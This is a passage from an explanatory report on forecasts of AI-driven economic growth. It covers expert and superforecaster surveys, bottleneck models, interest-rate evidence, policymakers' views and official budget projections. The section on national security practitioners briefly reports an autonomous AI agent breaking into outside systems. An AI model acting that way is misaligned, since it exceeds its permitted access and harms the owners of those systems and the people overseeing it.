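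Finally, the researchers published curves that pool the full range of each group's beliefs. These should be the best place to look for minority views, but the researchers capped them at 10% growth to stop a few extreme forecasts from dominating, so they can't show how much probability respondents gave to 30% growth. The cap doesn't affect the medians in the table.

In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put a shorter version of the questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers questions about AI every month. The median economist in LEAP gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the median in the first survey. This could be because LEAP's economists are different people, or because AI had improved in the meantime. The growth forecasts for 2050 in that scenario differed only slightly from the first survey's, at 4.0% for economists, 3.4% for superforecasters,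 5.0% for the public and 6.0% for AI experts. LEAP also includes computer scientists, whose median was 5.5%.

### A superforecaster's objections

The blogger Bayesian Investor was shocked by how little the other participants expected from AI. In the LEAP version of the survey, he or she gave the rapid scenario a 49% chance and made an unconditional forecast of 32% annual growth from 2030 to 2050, with an 80% range of 11% to 85%. Twenty years of growth at 32% would make the economy about 260 times as large, compared with 1.6 times at the 2.5% that most others expected.

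The blogger mainly argues that AI would speed up its own adoption. Economists often point out that businesses took decades to reorganise around electricity. But if AI can found and run new companies staffed mostly by other AI systems, adoption doesn't depend on old companies reorganising, because the new ones can take their customers. This is a good reason to doubt that past delays will recur, at least in industries that new companies can enter easily. It applies less to hospitals or power grids, where newcomers also need permits and buildings.

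The blogger also found no sign that other participants had considered what happens when labour is no longer scarce. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest model of this case, growth doesn't return to normal once every business uses AI, because people can keep building more robots.

The blogger suspects that many participants instead imagined AI improving quickly until 2030 and then stopping, so they didn't have to make strange predictions. One economist, by contrast, clearly knew that AI might transform the world, but doesn't seem to have tried very hard to work out what that would mean for output. For the best case in 2050, this person imagined "material utopia for all", entered growth of 20% and remarked that such numbers become somewhat meaningless.

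The blogger also complains about who took part. The researchers listed 2,209 people in the AI industry, including some duplicates, and only 30 completed the survey. Perhaps those who expected the most from AI were too busy building it to respond. The low response rate is a good reason not to treat the 5.3% as the industry's view, but it can't explain the other groups' answers. Of the 54 superforecasters invited, 38 took part, and their median forecast was lower than the AI experts'.

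The blogger concludes that many of the forecasts will prove too low by a factor of about ten. This judgement is unusual, since no other superforecaster in the first survey gave the rapid scenario such a high probability. But it shows that someone with a good forecasting record can read the same scenarios, see the same chart and predict a growth explosion.

### How important AI will be by 2040, and when AGI will arrive

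The LEAP panel has also rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by importance. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch).

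In April and May 2026, experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 8 by 2040, 24% that it would reach level 9 and 11% that it would reach level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same chances (34%, 23% and 8.5%). The public expected less, with an average level of 7.25, which puts AI between credit cards and electricity. The Searchlight Institute similarly found that the median American ranks AI on par with the smartphone and below electricity.

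The panel had answered the same question in the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The most common view among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". About three quarters of people stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

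These ratings are hard to reconcile with the growth forecasts. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. Yet in the February growth forecasts for 2050 by LEAP's experts, the median expert gave only a 10% chance of growth above 6.0%. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other. Agriculture changed nearly everything about how people lived, but over thousands of years, and economic growth stayed very slow by modern standards. AI might also transform politics, war or family life more than it transforms output. But to become as important as agriculture in less than two decades, AI would have to change the world far faster than agriculture did, and it's not clear that the experts had thought about what this would do to GDP.

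The panel is more cautious about AGI than its views on the rapid scenario might suggest. For this question, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would be by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

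Multiplying the experts' figures gives a chance of about 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. But in February, the median LEAP expert had given the rapid scenario a 20% chance by 2030. That scenario seems at least as demanding as AGI, since it includes highly skilled robots and requires AI to be as cheap as human workers. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that respondents only had to say which of three scenarios would be the closest match, so they could choose "rapid" for a world well past the moderate scenario that still lacked parts of the rapid one. If they pictured such a world when they forecast growth, their low forecasts are less surprising.

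AGI in this sense wouldn't necessarily start a growth explosion either. Few employers would replace a worker with a system that cost five times as much, and the definition leaves out physical work. An expert who expects AGI in 2050 might expect its largest economic effects many years later.

The panel also predicted when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours, as measured by METR. When the survey began in April, the longest tasks AI could do this reliably took a person an hour and a half. The median superforecaster expected eight hours by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. The length had been doubling every five to seven months, and if that continued, it would reach eight hours during 2027. In May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could handle tasks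 of just over three hours, which the median expert and superforecaster had not expected until around the end of the year.

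## Whether modest growth forecasts show misunderstanding or reasoned doubt

Economists who expect modest growth from very capable AI may have misunderstood what it could do to the economy, or they may have good reasons for doubt. The forecasts alone don't show which, but Karger and colleagues also asked for written explanations, which give a better idea.

### The reasons economists give

Slow adoption was the economists' most common reason. They noted that technologies such as electricity, cars and personal computers often took decades to produce any measurable gain in productivity. Some pointed to limits on energy, chips and data centre construction. Others mentioned trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and falling immigration. For the rapid scenario, some also thought growth could suffer if many people left work or society became unstable.

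Some of these reasons fit a world of very capable AI better than others. A shortage of power stations could hold back even an economy run by machines. An ageing population slows growth because it leaves fewer workers, which matters much less if factories can build robots to replace them. An economist who cites ageing when forecasting growth in the rapid scenario may not have thought the scenario through, though ageing is a good reason for a low unconditional forecast.

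Slow adoption could justify a low forecast for 2050, depending on how slow it is. Electrification took about 40 years and computerisation about 20, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). If AI met the description of the rapid scenario in 2030 and then spread as slowly as electricity, much of its effect would come after 2050, but if it spread like computers, most would have come by then. AI could spread faster still if it sped up its own adoption.

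The unconditional forecasts suggest that the median economist sees AI as similar to the computer boom of the late 1990s. That boom raised growth in total factor productivity (the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain) by about 0.65 percentage points. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economists' forecasts imply a boost from AI about half that size by 2030 and similar to the computer boom's by 2050.

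### Tasks that only people can do

The bottleneck argument is that a few tasks AI can't do may hold back everything else. Suppose nurses spend three hours on records and planning for every hour they spend with a patient. If AI takes over the paperwork at almost no cost, the same nurses can see four times as many patients. Output quadruples and then stops rising, however good AI becomes at paperwork. If the whole economy worked like this, the change would add about 7% a year to output if it took 20 years, or about 3.5% a year if it took 40. Someone can therefore expect extremely capable AI, do the arithmetic correctly and still predict fairly ordinary growth.

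Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people rarely need things in such fixed proportions. Cheap monitoring at home, for example, might replace some of the nurse's visits. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 when the proportions are fixed, as in the nursing example, and rises as it becomes easier to replace one thing with another. If people must still do a share f of all tasks and machines can do unlimited amounts of the rest, then for σ below 1 output in their model rises by a factor of

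(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

The table shows how much larger output becomes.

| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times | 2,200 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 89 times | 400 times | 22,000 times |

Estimates of σ for equipment and labour in the United States range from 0.45 to 0.87, so Erdil and Besiroglu consider a value of one third pessimistic. Even at that value, output would rise eightfold if people were left with a quarter of all tasks. If the increase took about eight years, growth would average 30% a year.

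The very large numbers in the table deserve less trust. The estimates of σ come from an economy where machines were never close to free, and may not hold if machines become nearly free. The amount of work machines could do would also be limited. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world at the time could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. If AI never supplied more than nine times as much work as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

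The formula also helps explain why growth might stay ordinary for a long time before it exploded. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and AI takes over another 1% of all tasks every year. Output grows by 2% in the first year, by 4% when people still do 50% of tasks, by 23% when they do 10%, and by 31% when they do 8%. Two economists could therefore both expect decades of ordinary growth and disagree only about whether AI will ever do the last few tasks.

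### Other limits, and the odds overall

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider whether the planet is big enough for such growth. Cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5 million of its 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and the sunlight that reaches Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. They conclude that output could rise at least a hundredfold without any gain in efficiency. This is a good answer to the worry that resources will soon run out, but many economists worry about how quickly anyone can build, since even a power line may take ten years. On speed, Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in single years. A growth explosion would have to be twice as fast as China's best years. They judge this feasible because AI would help with the building, but they can't calculate whether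 it is.

Governments could also hold AI back. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers defeated the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu expect limits on AI to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. The English example is only partly relevant, because England wanted to keep the technology from its rivals while still using it at home.

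Another reason for doubt is the lack of a precedent, since growth stayed steady when electricity and computers arrived. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this as a strong reason to doubt that a new technology will make growth explode, and they wouldn't expect fusion power to do so. They make an exception for AI that can replace workers, because it would remove the limit on labour. The lack of a precedent is therefore a better reason to doubt an explosion from AI that only assists workers than from AI that can replace them.

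In all, they examine nine objections and estimate how likely each is to prevent explosive growth. They call five "unlikely" to do so, which on their scale means a 10% to 33% chance. These concern regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, AI that is hard to control, and faulty statistics. They give the other four a 1% to 10% chance: research that turns out harder than expected, a preference for human service, the lack of precedent, and the laws of physics.

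Each of the nine objections has a small chance of preventing an explosion, but those chances add up. If the objections were independent, these ranges would give a 9% to 57% chance that none of them prevented one. They are probably connected, though, because AI clever enough to get around one bottleneck can probably get around others. This makes it more likely that all nine fail together.

Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" (33% to 66% on their scale) if AI able to do nearly all work arrives. Elsewhere they give roughly even odds without that condition, which is compatible with the first estimate only if they also think such AI will probably arrive. They consider any estimate below 20% unreasonably low once such AI exists. Clancy's estimate of 10% to 20% for a similar question would be at or below that limit, but not because Clancy misjudged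 how large the change would be.

### Where forecasters part ways

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters differ mainly because they expect different kinds of AI. In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, Cunningham writes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Cunningham also thinks many economists treat AI as a one-time shock that the economy then absorbs, when AI may keep getting better.

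Acemoglu's low estimate fits this account. He separates easy tasks, such as transcribing a recording, from hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough. Easy tasks have a clear measure of success. The right way to do a hard task depends on context, and even a good result may be difficult to recognise. Acemoglu expects AI to manage mostly the easy tasks, and so to affect only about 5% of output. Korinek sees difficulty as a continuous scale and expects AI to keep moving on to harder tasks. In one of his scenarios, growth reaches 18% a year.

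In a commentary on how far apart forecasters are, AI Frontiers describes these two projections as 25-fold apart, dividing 18% by Acemoglu's 0.71%. But 0.71% is Acemoglu's total for ten years, or about 0.07% a year, while 18% is for one year. The gap is therefore roughly 250-fold, ten times what the commentary reports, although the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing.

Karger and colleagues disagree with Cunningham. They used a variance decomposition, a calculation that splits the spread of forecasts into parts. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) They fitted a bell curve to each economist's growth forecasts for the rapid scenario, and worked out what the economist must have expected in the slow and moderate scenarios combined. Now imagine picking a scenario at random according to its probability, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's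 curve. If you did this many times, the growth rates would vary for four reasons:

| Source of variation in growth | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

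Most of the variation in growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Economists disagree with one another far more about how a given level of AI would affect growth than about how likely that level is. Karger and colleagues conclude that the dispute is mainly about economics.

However, the scenarios may account for so little because these economists expected so little from rapid progress. With two scenarios, the variance between them is

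p(1 − p)d²

where p is the probability of the rapid scenario and d is the difference in expected growth. The average economist put p at 0.14, and d was only about one percentage point. That gives a variance of about 0.12, out of a total of 2.2. If the economists had expected rapid progress to raise growth from 2.5% to 30%, the same formula would give about 91, and the scenarios would account for nearly all the variance. The likelihood of rapid AI progress matters little to people who think it would add one point to growth, and enormously to people who think it would add 27.

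The decomposition therefore explains why the surveyed economists differ from one another, but not why they differ from people who expect an explosion. Cunningham could be right about that larger gap. The 10% cap on growth also reduced the influence of anyone who did expect one.

The second row may also include some disagreement about AI. Two economists who agree that AI will fit the rapid scenario in 2030 may imagine very different AI in 2050, and the calculation counts that difference as disagreement about growth. Karger and colleagues accept that even for 2030, respondents may have pictured different AI in the same scenario, but they judge from the written explanations that this had little effect.

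A small 2025 study has the same difficulty. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When they assumed that AI could beat people at month-long research projects, the medians were much closer, at 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

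The superforecasters and experts disagreed about what faster progress would do to the world. For each extreme event they were asked about, such as a doubling of world energy use in a single year, the median superforecaster gave a chance below 0.5% and the median expert gave more than 18%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration. It supports Karger and colleagues less than it appears to, because some of the forecasters were predicting the effects of different kinds of AI. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. Someone could also doubt these events without doubting a growth explosion, because an economy that grew by 30% a year wouldn't need to double its energy use in a single year.

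### Past forecasts and current growth

Epoch AI compared 421 people's predictions of AI progress in 2025 with what happened, and the median forecasts did fairly well. The forecasters had joined the survey mostly through a newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| What they predicted for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
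|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems solved | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Real software problems solved | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks completed | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Professional cybersecurity challenges solved | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

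They underestimated revenue the most, even though they took rapid AI progress very seriously. Part of the error came from an outdated starting value, but many forecasters also expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew nearly fivefold. LEAP's forecasters were also too cautious about how soon AI could handle long software tasks.

This record is a reason to raise forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but it is much weaker evidence about growth. Revenue of $30 billion is about a thousandth of US output. Forecasters who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 were also no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later.

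The latest US growth figures are strong but nowhere near explosive. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) reports that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. Output therefore rose by about 1.1% in three months, whereas in a growth explosion it would rise by almost 7%. Single quarters also vary a lot. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) lists annual rates of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) gives an estimate of 2.9% for the last quarter of 2026.

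Output per hour worked is a more direct sign of technology's effect. It rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, according to revised figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Businesses produced more while hours worked did not change, and workers received 52.7% of output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. People who expect machines to replace labour would predict both results, but one quarter is weak evidence. Since late 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with an average of 2.2% since 1947, and total hours have risen slightly.

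The productivity figures are also too imprecise to test the most modest forecasts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth over the past year at 2.1%, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and later revised it to 2.4%. That 0.3-point revision is about four times the yearly gain Acemoglu expects from AI.

Since ordinary growth today doesn't rule out an explosion later, AI Frontiers suggests watching for earlier signs. If copywriters' wages fell while nurses' and teachers' held up, that would suggest AI was still confined to Acemoglu's easy tasks. If scientific discoveries began to rise with computing power instead of the number of researchers, the feedback loop behind explosive growth might have started. In May 2026, AI Frontiers saw neither a narrowing of wage gaps between occupations nor a rise in scientific productivity, and judged that the sceptics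 were ahead for now.

### What interest rates reveal about investors

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations could be more informative than survey answers. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. Borrowers must therefore offer them a higher real interest rate (the rate after inflation). People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save.

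In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They argued that either investors were right that AI was unlikely to transform the world in that time, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would. They developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

A simplified calculation shows how much interest rates might rise. It assumes that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and that investors at first expect the economy to grow by 2.5% a year for ten years. If they became certain that it would grow by 30% a year instead, the ten-year real interest rate should rise by more than 27 percentage points. The table shows how the rate would change if investors gave other futures a 10% chance.

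| What investors give a 10% chance | Rise in the ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Growth of 15% a year for ten years | about 0.7 points |
| Growth of 30% a year for ten years | about 1 point |
| Human extinction within ten years | about 1.1 points |

Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think an upheaval is likely, though they may not have ruled one out. Rates also provide almost no evidence of how large a boom investors have in mind. Growth of 30% for ten years would make the economy more than three times as large as growth of 15% would, but it would have nearly the same effect on interest rates, because an extra dollar is already worth little to someone four times as rich and can't lose much more of its value.

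There are several objections to reading interest rates this way. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that "economic growth" can mean different things. For example, if AI led to a treatment that added decades to people's lives, an extra dollar might be worth more to them in the future than now, even if they were much richer by then, so they would want to save. People who fear extinction may also keep saving, because money is useful only in the futures where they survive.

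People might even save more because they expect AI to transform the economy. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that try to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives. They accept a lower return on productive capital, such as machines and buildings, in exchange for a better position afterwards. In the model, interest rates still rise well before any breakthrough, but they no longer match the return on that capital. This makes it harder to infer an investor's view of AI from the return on any one asset.

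The low rates that Chow and colleagues observed also date from early 2023, so they are evidence of what investors expected before most of the progress that has surprised even optimistic forecasters.

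## What policymakers say about rapid growth and what they plan for

Lawmakers and officials rarely say how fast they think AI could make the economy grow. They talk far more about safety, jobs and competition with China, and their budgets use ordinary growth rates. A few researchers have tried to find out what policymakers think by searching their public statements or surveying them confidentially.

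### Members of Congress

An informal online analysis, posted by early 2026, used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for public statements on AI by every member of the US Congress. A second model, GPT-4o, then scored how seriously each member took AGI, how much they worried about human extinction and how much they focused on China. The search found no substantial statements by 151 members. Roughly 20 members, about 4% of Congress, seemed to take AGI seriously.

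The author's list of lawmakers is evenly split by party, with ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent. Some of the evidence for including them is thin. Representative Dan Crenshaw is listed for a 2023 podcast with Yudkowsky, and Representative Eric Burlison for saying that AI would probably be among the most consequential technologies of the century. That would make AI about as important as electricity, a view that many people who expect ordinary growth would share.

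In the statements quoted, none of these members mentions a rate of economic growth. Senator Chris Murphy, who fears that democracy could collapse under AI's economic and spiritual effects, probably comes closest. Representative Ted Lieu compared AI so far to the steam engine and expected it to become a "supersonic jet engine" within a few years. He clearly expects acceleration, but no one could derive a growth rate from the comparison. Most of the others spoke about extinction, weapons or a race with China.

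The author checked only some of the scores and warned that they were noisy. The search also predates the AI incidents and legislation of summer and autumn 2026, so more members may take AGI seriously now.

### National security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports how 111 people answered questions from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. The group included former under secretaries, retired generals and congressional staff.

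These practitioners' median date for AGI, which the survey defined as human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. Their median date for superintelligence was 2038, though twenty people said AGI would never lead to it. By contrast, the answers from LEAP's experts imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Part of the gap may come from the definitions, because LEAP's AGI also had to be commercially available at a limited cost.

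The survey's published findings include no forecast of economic growth. The nearest evidence is an open question about what AI could offer humanity. More than half of the answers mentioned health, and over a quarter mentioned abundance or relief from work. One respondent hoped for "functionally infinite material abundance", which would take far more than a few years of 30% growth. Another named the "biggest productivity increase in human history", though growth of 6% or 7% a year might be enough for that. Both were describing what AI could offer, and may not have expected it to happen.

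Respondents also said how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. About a third put the limit below 1%, a quarter put it at 5% or more, and another quarter were too unsure to name one. A sensible answer depends on how large the benefits would be, which the question, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe it, did not specify. Someone might refuse a 1% risk for a slightly larger economy but hesitate to refuse it for one fourteen times larger.

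When asked what their colleagues understood least about AI, respondents most often mentioned its speed. "They think they have time to act, react, and plan," one wrote. Several thought officials fail to see how quickly AI's capabilities compound. This is the most direct testimony that American officials underestimate exponential growth, but it is second-hand and concerns AI's capabilities, not its effect on economic output. Some respondents thought their colleagues overestimated AI in certain areas.

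For each milestone, the respondents forecast an early date, a best guess and a late date. Seventeen gave dates in an impossible order, such as a best guess later than the late date, and two more gave all three in reverse.

The institute recruited people through its professional networks, so those who already cared about AI were more likely to take part. The Future of Life Institute, which hosts a public call to prohibit superintelligence, supported the work. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that the survey closed in July, just before an autonomous AI agent broke into outside systems in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

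### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports an older survey, from around the time of ChatGPT's release. It questioned 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Of these officials, 38% expected AI to make the US economy grow between 2025 and 2050, 24% expected it to make the economy shrink, 16% expected no effect and 22% didn't know.

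The question covered only the direction of the change, not its size. Even so, a large majority either did not expect AI to raise output or had no view. The officials were more pessimistic about their own communities, where 41% expected AI to lower incomes and 22% expected it to raise them.

Just over half of the local officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to face any in the next few years. These answers date from around ChatGPT's first release, so they are now more useful as history than as a guide to what local officials currently think.

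### The growth rates in official plans

Governments have to forecast growth because it determines how much tax they expect to collect. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency, makes these forecasts for the US Congress. The table compares its long-term projection, from *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), with the Trump administration's, as reported by AEI, a Washington think tank. The IMF's forecasts come from *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026).

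| Forecast | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| CBO, United States, 2027–2036 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| IMF, advanced economies, 2027 | 1.9% | 37 years |
| IMF, United States, 2027 | 2.3% | 30 years |
| Trump administration, United States, next decade | 3.0% | 23 years |
| IMF, world, 2027 | 3.4% | 21 years |

CBO's forecast assumes AI will raise annual productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points. By 2036 this makes output 1% higher than without AI, according to Fortune (2026). In a growth explosion, the economy would grow by that much in about two weeks.

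CBO's forecast considers generative AI applications "currently in production", according to Quartz, and assumes that businesses will take years to integrate them, which partly explains why the boost is so small. CBO's figure is therefore close to Acemoglu's, which rests on similar assumptions. The forecast does not estimate the effect of machines that could replace workers.

In October 2026, Phillip Swagel, the director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), said that the agency had detected faster growth in total factor productivity. He said its next forecasts, due in early 2027, would include its views on AI and show stronger growth (Ma 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone can steady the national debt*).

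The Trump administration is more optimistic than CBO. AI seems to be a significant part of its case for 3% growth, according to the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026). The administration has also cited AI's productivity gains in demanding lower interest rates, according to Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026). Yet its growth forecast is only 1.2 percentage points above CBO's, and a decade of 3% growth would be good but unremarkable by the standards of the last century.

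In its October outlook, the IMF treats AI mostly as a source of demand for chips and other equipment. It assumes that this demand, which has helped to offset the damage from high oil prices, will moderate. Its economists write that the world economy is "not simply slowing or accelerating", because growth is moving towards countries that supply AI hardware and away from those that depend on imported energy. They expect the euro area to grow by only 1.1% in 2026, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). Speaking about jobs, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called AI "a slow moving tsunami". The IMF estimates that AI will improve, downgrade or eliminate around 40% of jobs over time.

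Economists at the World Bank and the US Federal Reserve are similarly cautious. In *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), World Bank economists expect the long slowdown in the world economy's sustainable growth rate to continue. They think AI could speed up growth, but that the effect is highly uncertain. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had small effects on productivity so far. They attribute the recent rise in productivity mainly to causes that predate generative AI. They also think AI shows signs of being a general purpose technology, the kind that raises productivity for many years.

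Even some economists who don't expect explosive growth expect much faster growth than these institutions do. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, answer "probably not". They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, but suggest 4% to 5% as a reasonable baseline, more than twice CBO's projection.

### How much growth the debt would need

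The same October discussion shows what American officials regard as fast growth. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that 3% growth would be enough for the country to outgrow its debt. Swagel roughly estimated that it would take 5% to 6% after inflation, or 7% to 8% before it, and he thought growth alone probably could not solve the problem.

We can check Swagel's estimate. Let d be the debt as a share of GDP, r the interest rate on it and g the growth of GDP before adjusting for inflation. Let p be the primary deficit, which is the government's deficit before interest payments, also as a share of GDP. Next year's debt ratio is then

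d(1 + r)/(1 + g) + p

and the ratio stays constant when

p = d(g − r)/(1 + g)

The debt is now about 100% of GDP. With growth of 7.5% and an interest rate of 4.5%, the midpoints of Swagel's ranges, a primary deficit of 2.8% of GDP would keep that ratio steady. CBO puts this year's primary deficit at 2.6%, so the estimate is about right.

If the economy instead grew by 30% after inflation, prices rose by 2%, and the government still paid 4.5% interest, its debt would fall from 100% of GDP to about 81% in a year. But investors who expected such growth to last would demand far higher interest rates, which the government would have to pay whenever it replaced old debt. If the interest rate on its debt rose to match the growth rate of nominal GDP, the debt ratio would rise each year by the primary deficit instead of falling. Very fast growth would therefore not automatically solve the debt problem,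 and a treasury that took such growth seriously would need to study interest rates as carefully as output.

### Official scenarios of faster growth

No official body appears to have published a numerical model of growth close to 30% a year. The White House economists who wrote of "absolutely explosive growth" left that case out of their analysis. CBO has examined only slightly faster growth. In one of its 2025 scenarios, productivity grew 0.5 percentage points a year faster, which would hold the debt at about 113% of GDP, according to The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025).

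CBO's scenarios for 2026 are even less helpful. *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* describes four, all of which would increase deficits. The worst would add $379 billion, or about 1.6%, to a ten-year total of $24.4 trillion.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published the boldest picture, a chart by Wynne and Derr with one line for a "benign" singularity, in which machines learn to produce everything, and another for human extinction. Their preferred scenario, which adds 0.3 percentage points to productivity growth for a decade, would make output per person only a few thousand dollars higher in 2050. They call this "not earth shattering". In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, the political scientist Sean Richey rightly complains that the two extreme lines are not based on a model or even a spreadsheet.

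*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) comes closer to what a finance ministry would need. Elmendorf used to run CBO, though the paper is not an official one. Its scenarios range from broad productivity gains to large-scale, permanent job losses. CBO projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP to 175% by 2056. According to The Center Square, faster growth would limit that rise to about 126% in the scenario with the worst job losses. Debt would still outgrow the economy over those thirty years, which suggests that growth in this scenario is far from explosive.

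Elmendorf warned that the lower figure assumes the government does nothing for people who lose their jobs, which he neither expected nor recommended. He would assume a larger boost from AI than CBO does, but doubted anyone could know the right number. He said Congress was "definitely behind" and that he had seen no sign it was considering AI's effects on taxes and spending.

The most detailed official-looking model of very fast growth is a set of scenarios that Korinek and colleagues wrote for the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI. In the extreme scenario, with growth of 15% a year, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. A government could run similar calculations without accepting the company's view of how likely the scenarios are.

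### The political initiatives of autumn 2026

AI received far more political attention in autumn 2026, but the main initiatives were not about economic growth. President Trump signed a voluntary accord with AI companies on the same day he ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence". Six of the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). A government could want these safety measures whether it expected 2% or 30% growth.

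The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September, focuses more on speed. It would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Casar later prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

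That ban would target the research loop behind an intelligence explosion. It would not necessarily prevent a growth explosion, which in Trammell and Korinek's simplest model needs no further improvement in technology once machines can replace workers. A legislator worried mainly about the speed of economic change would also have to consider how quickly businesses build and use such machines.

In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and repeated the call for a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). The phrase conveys great urgency but does not indicate how fast he expects output to grow.

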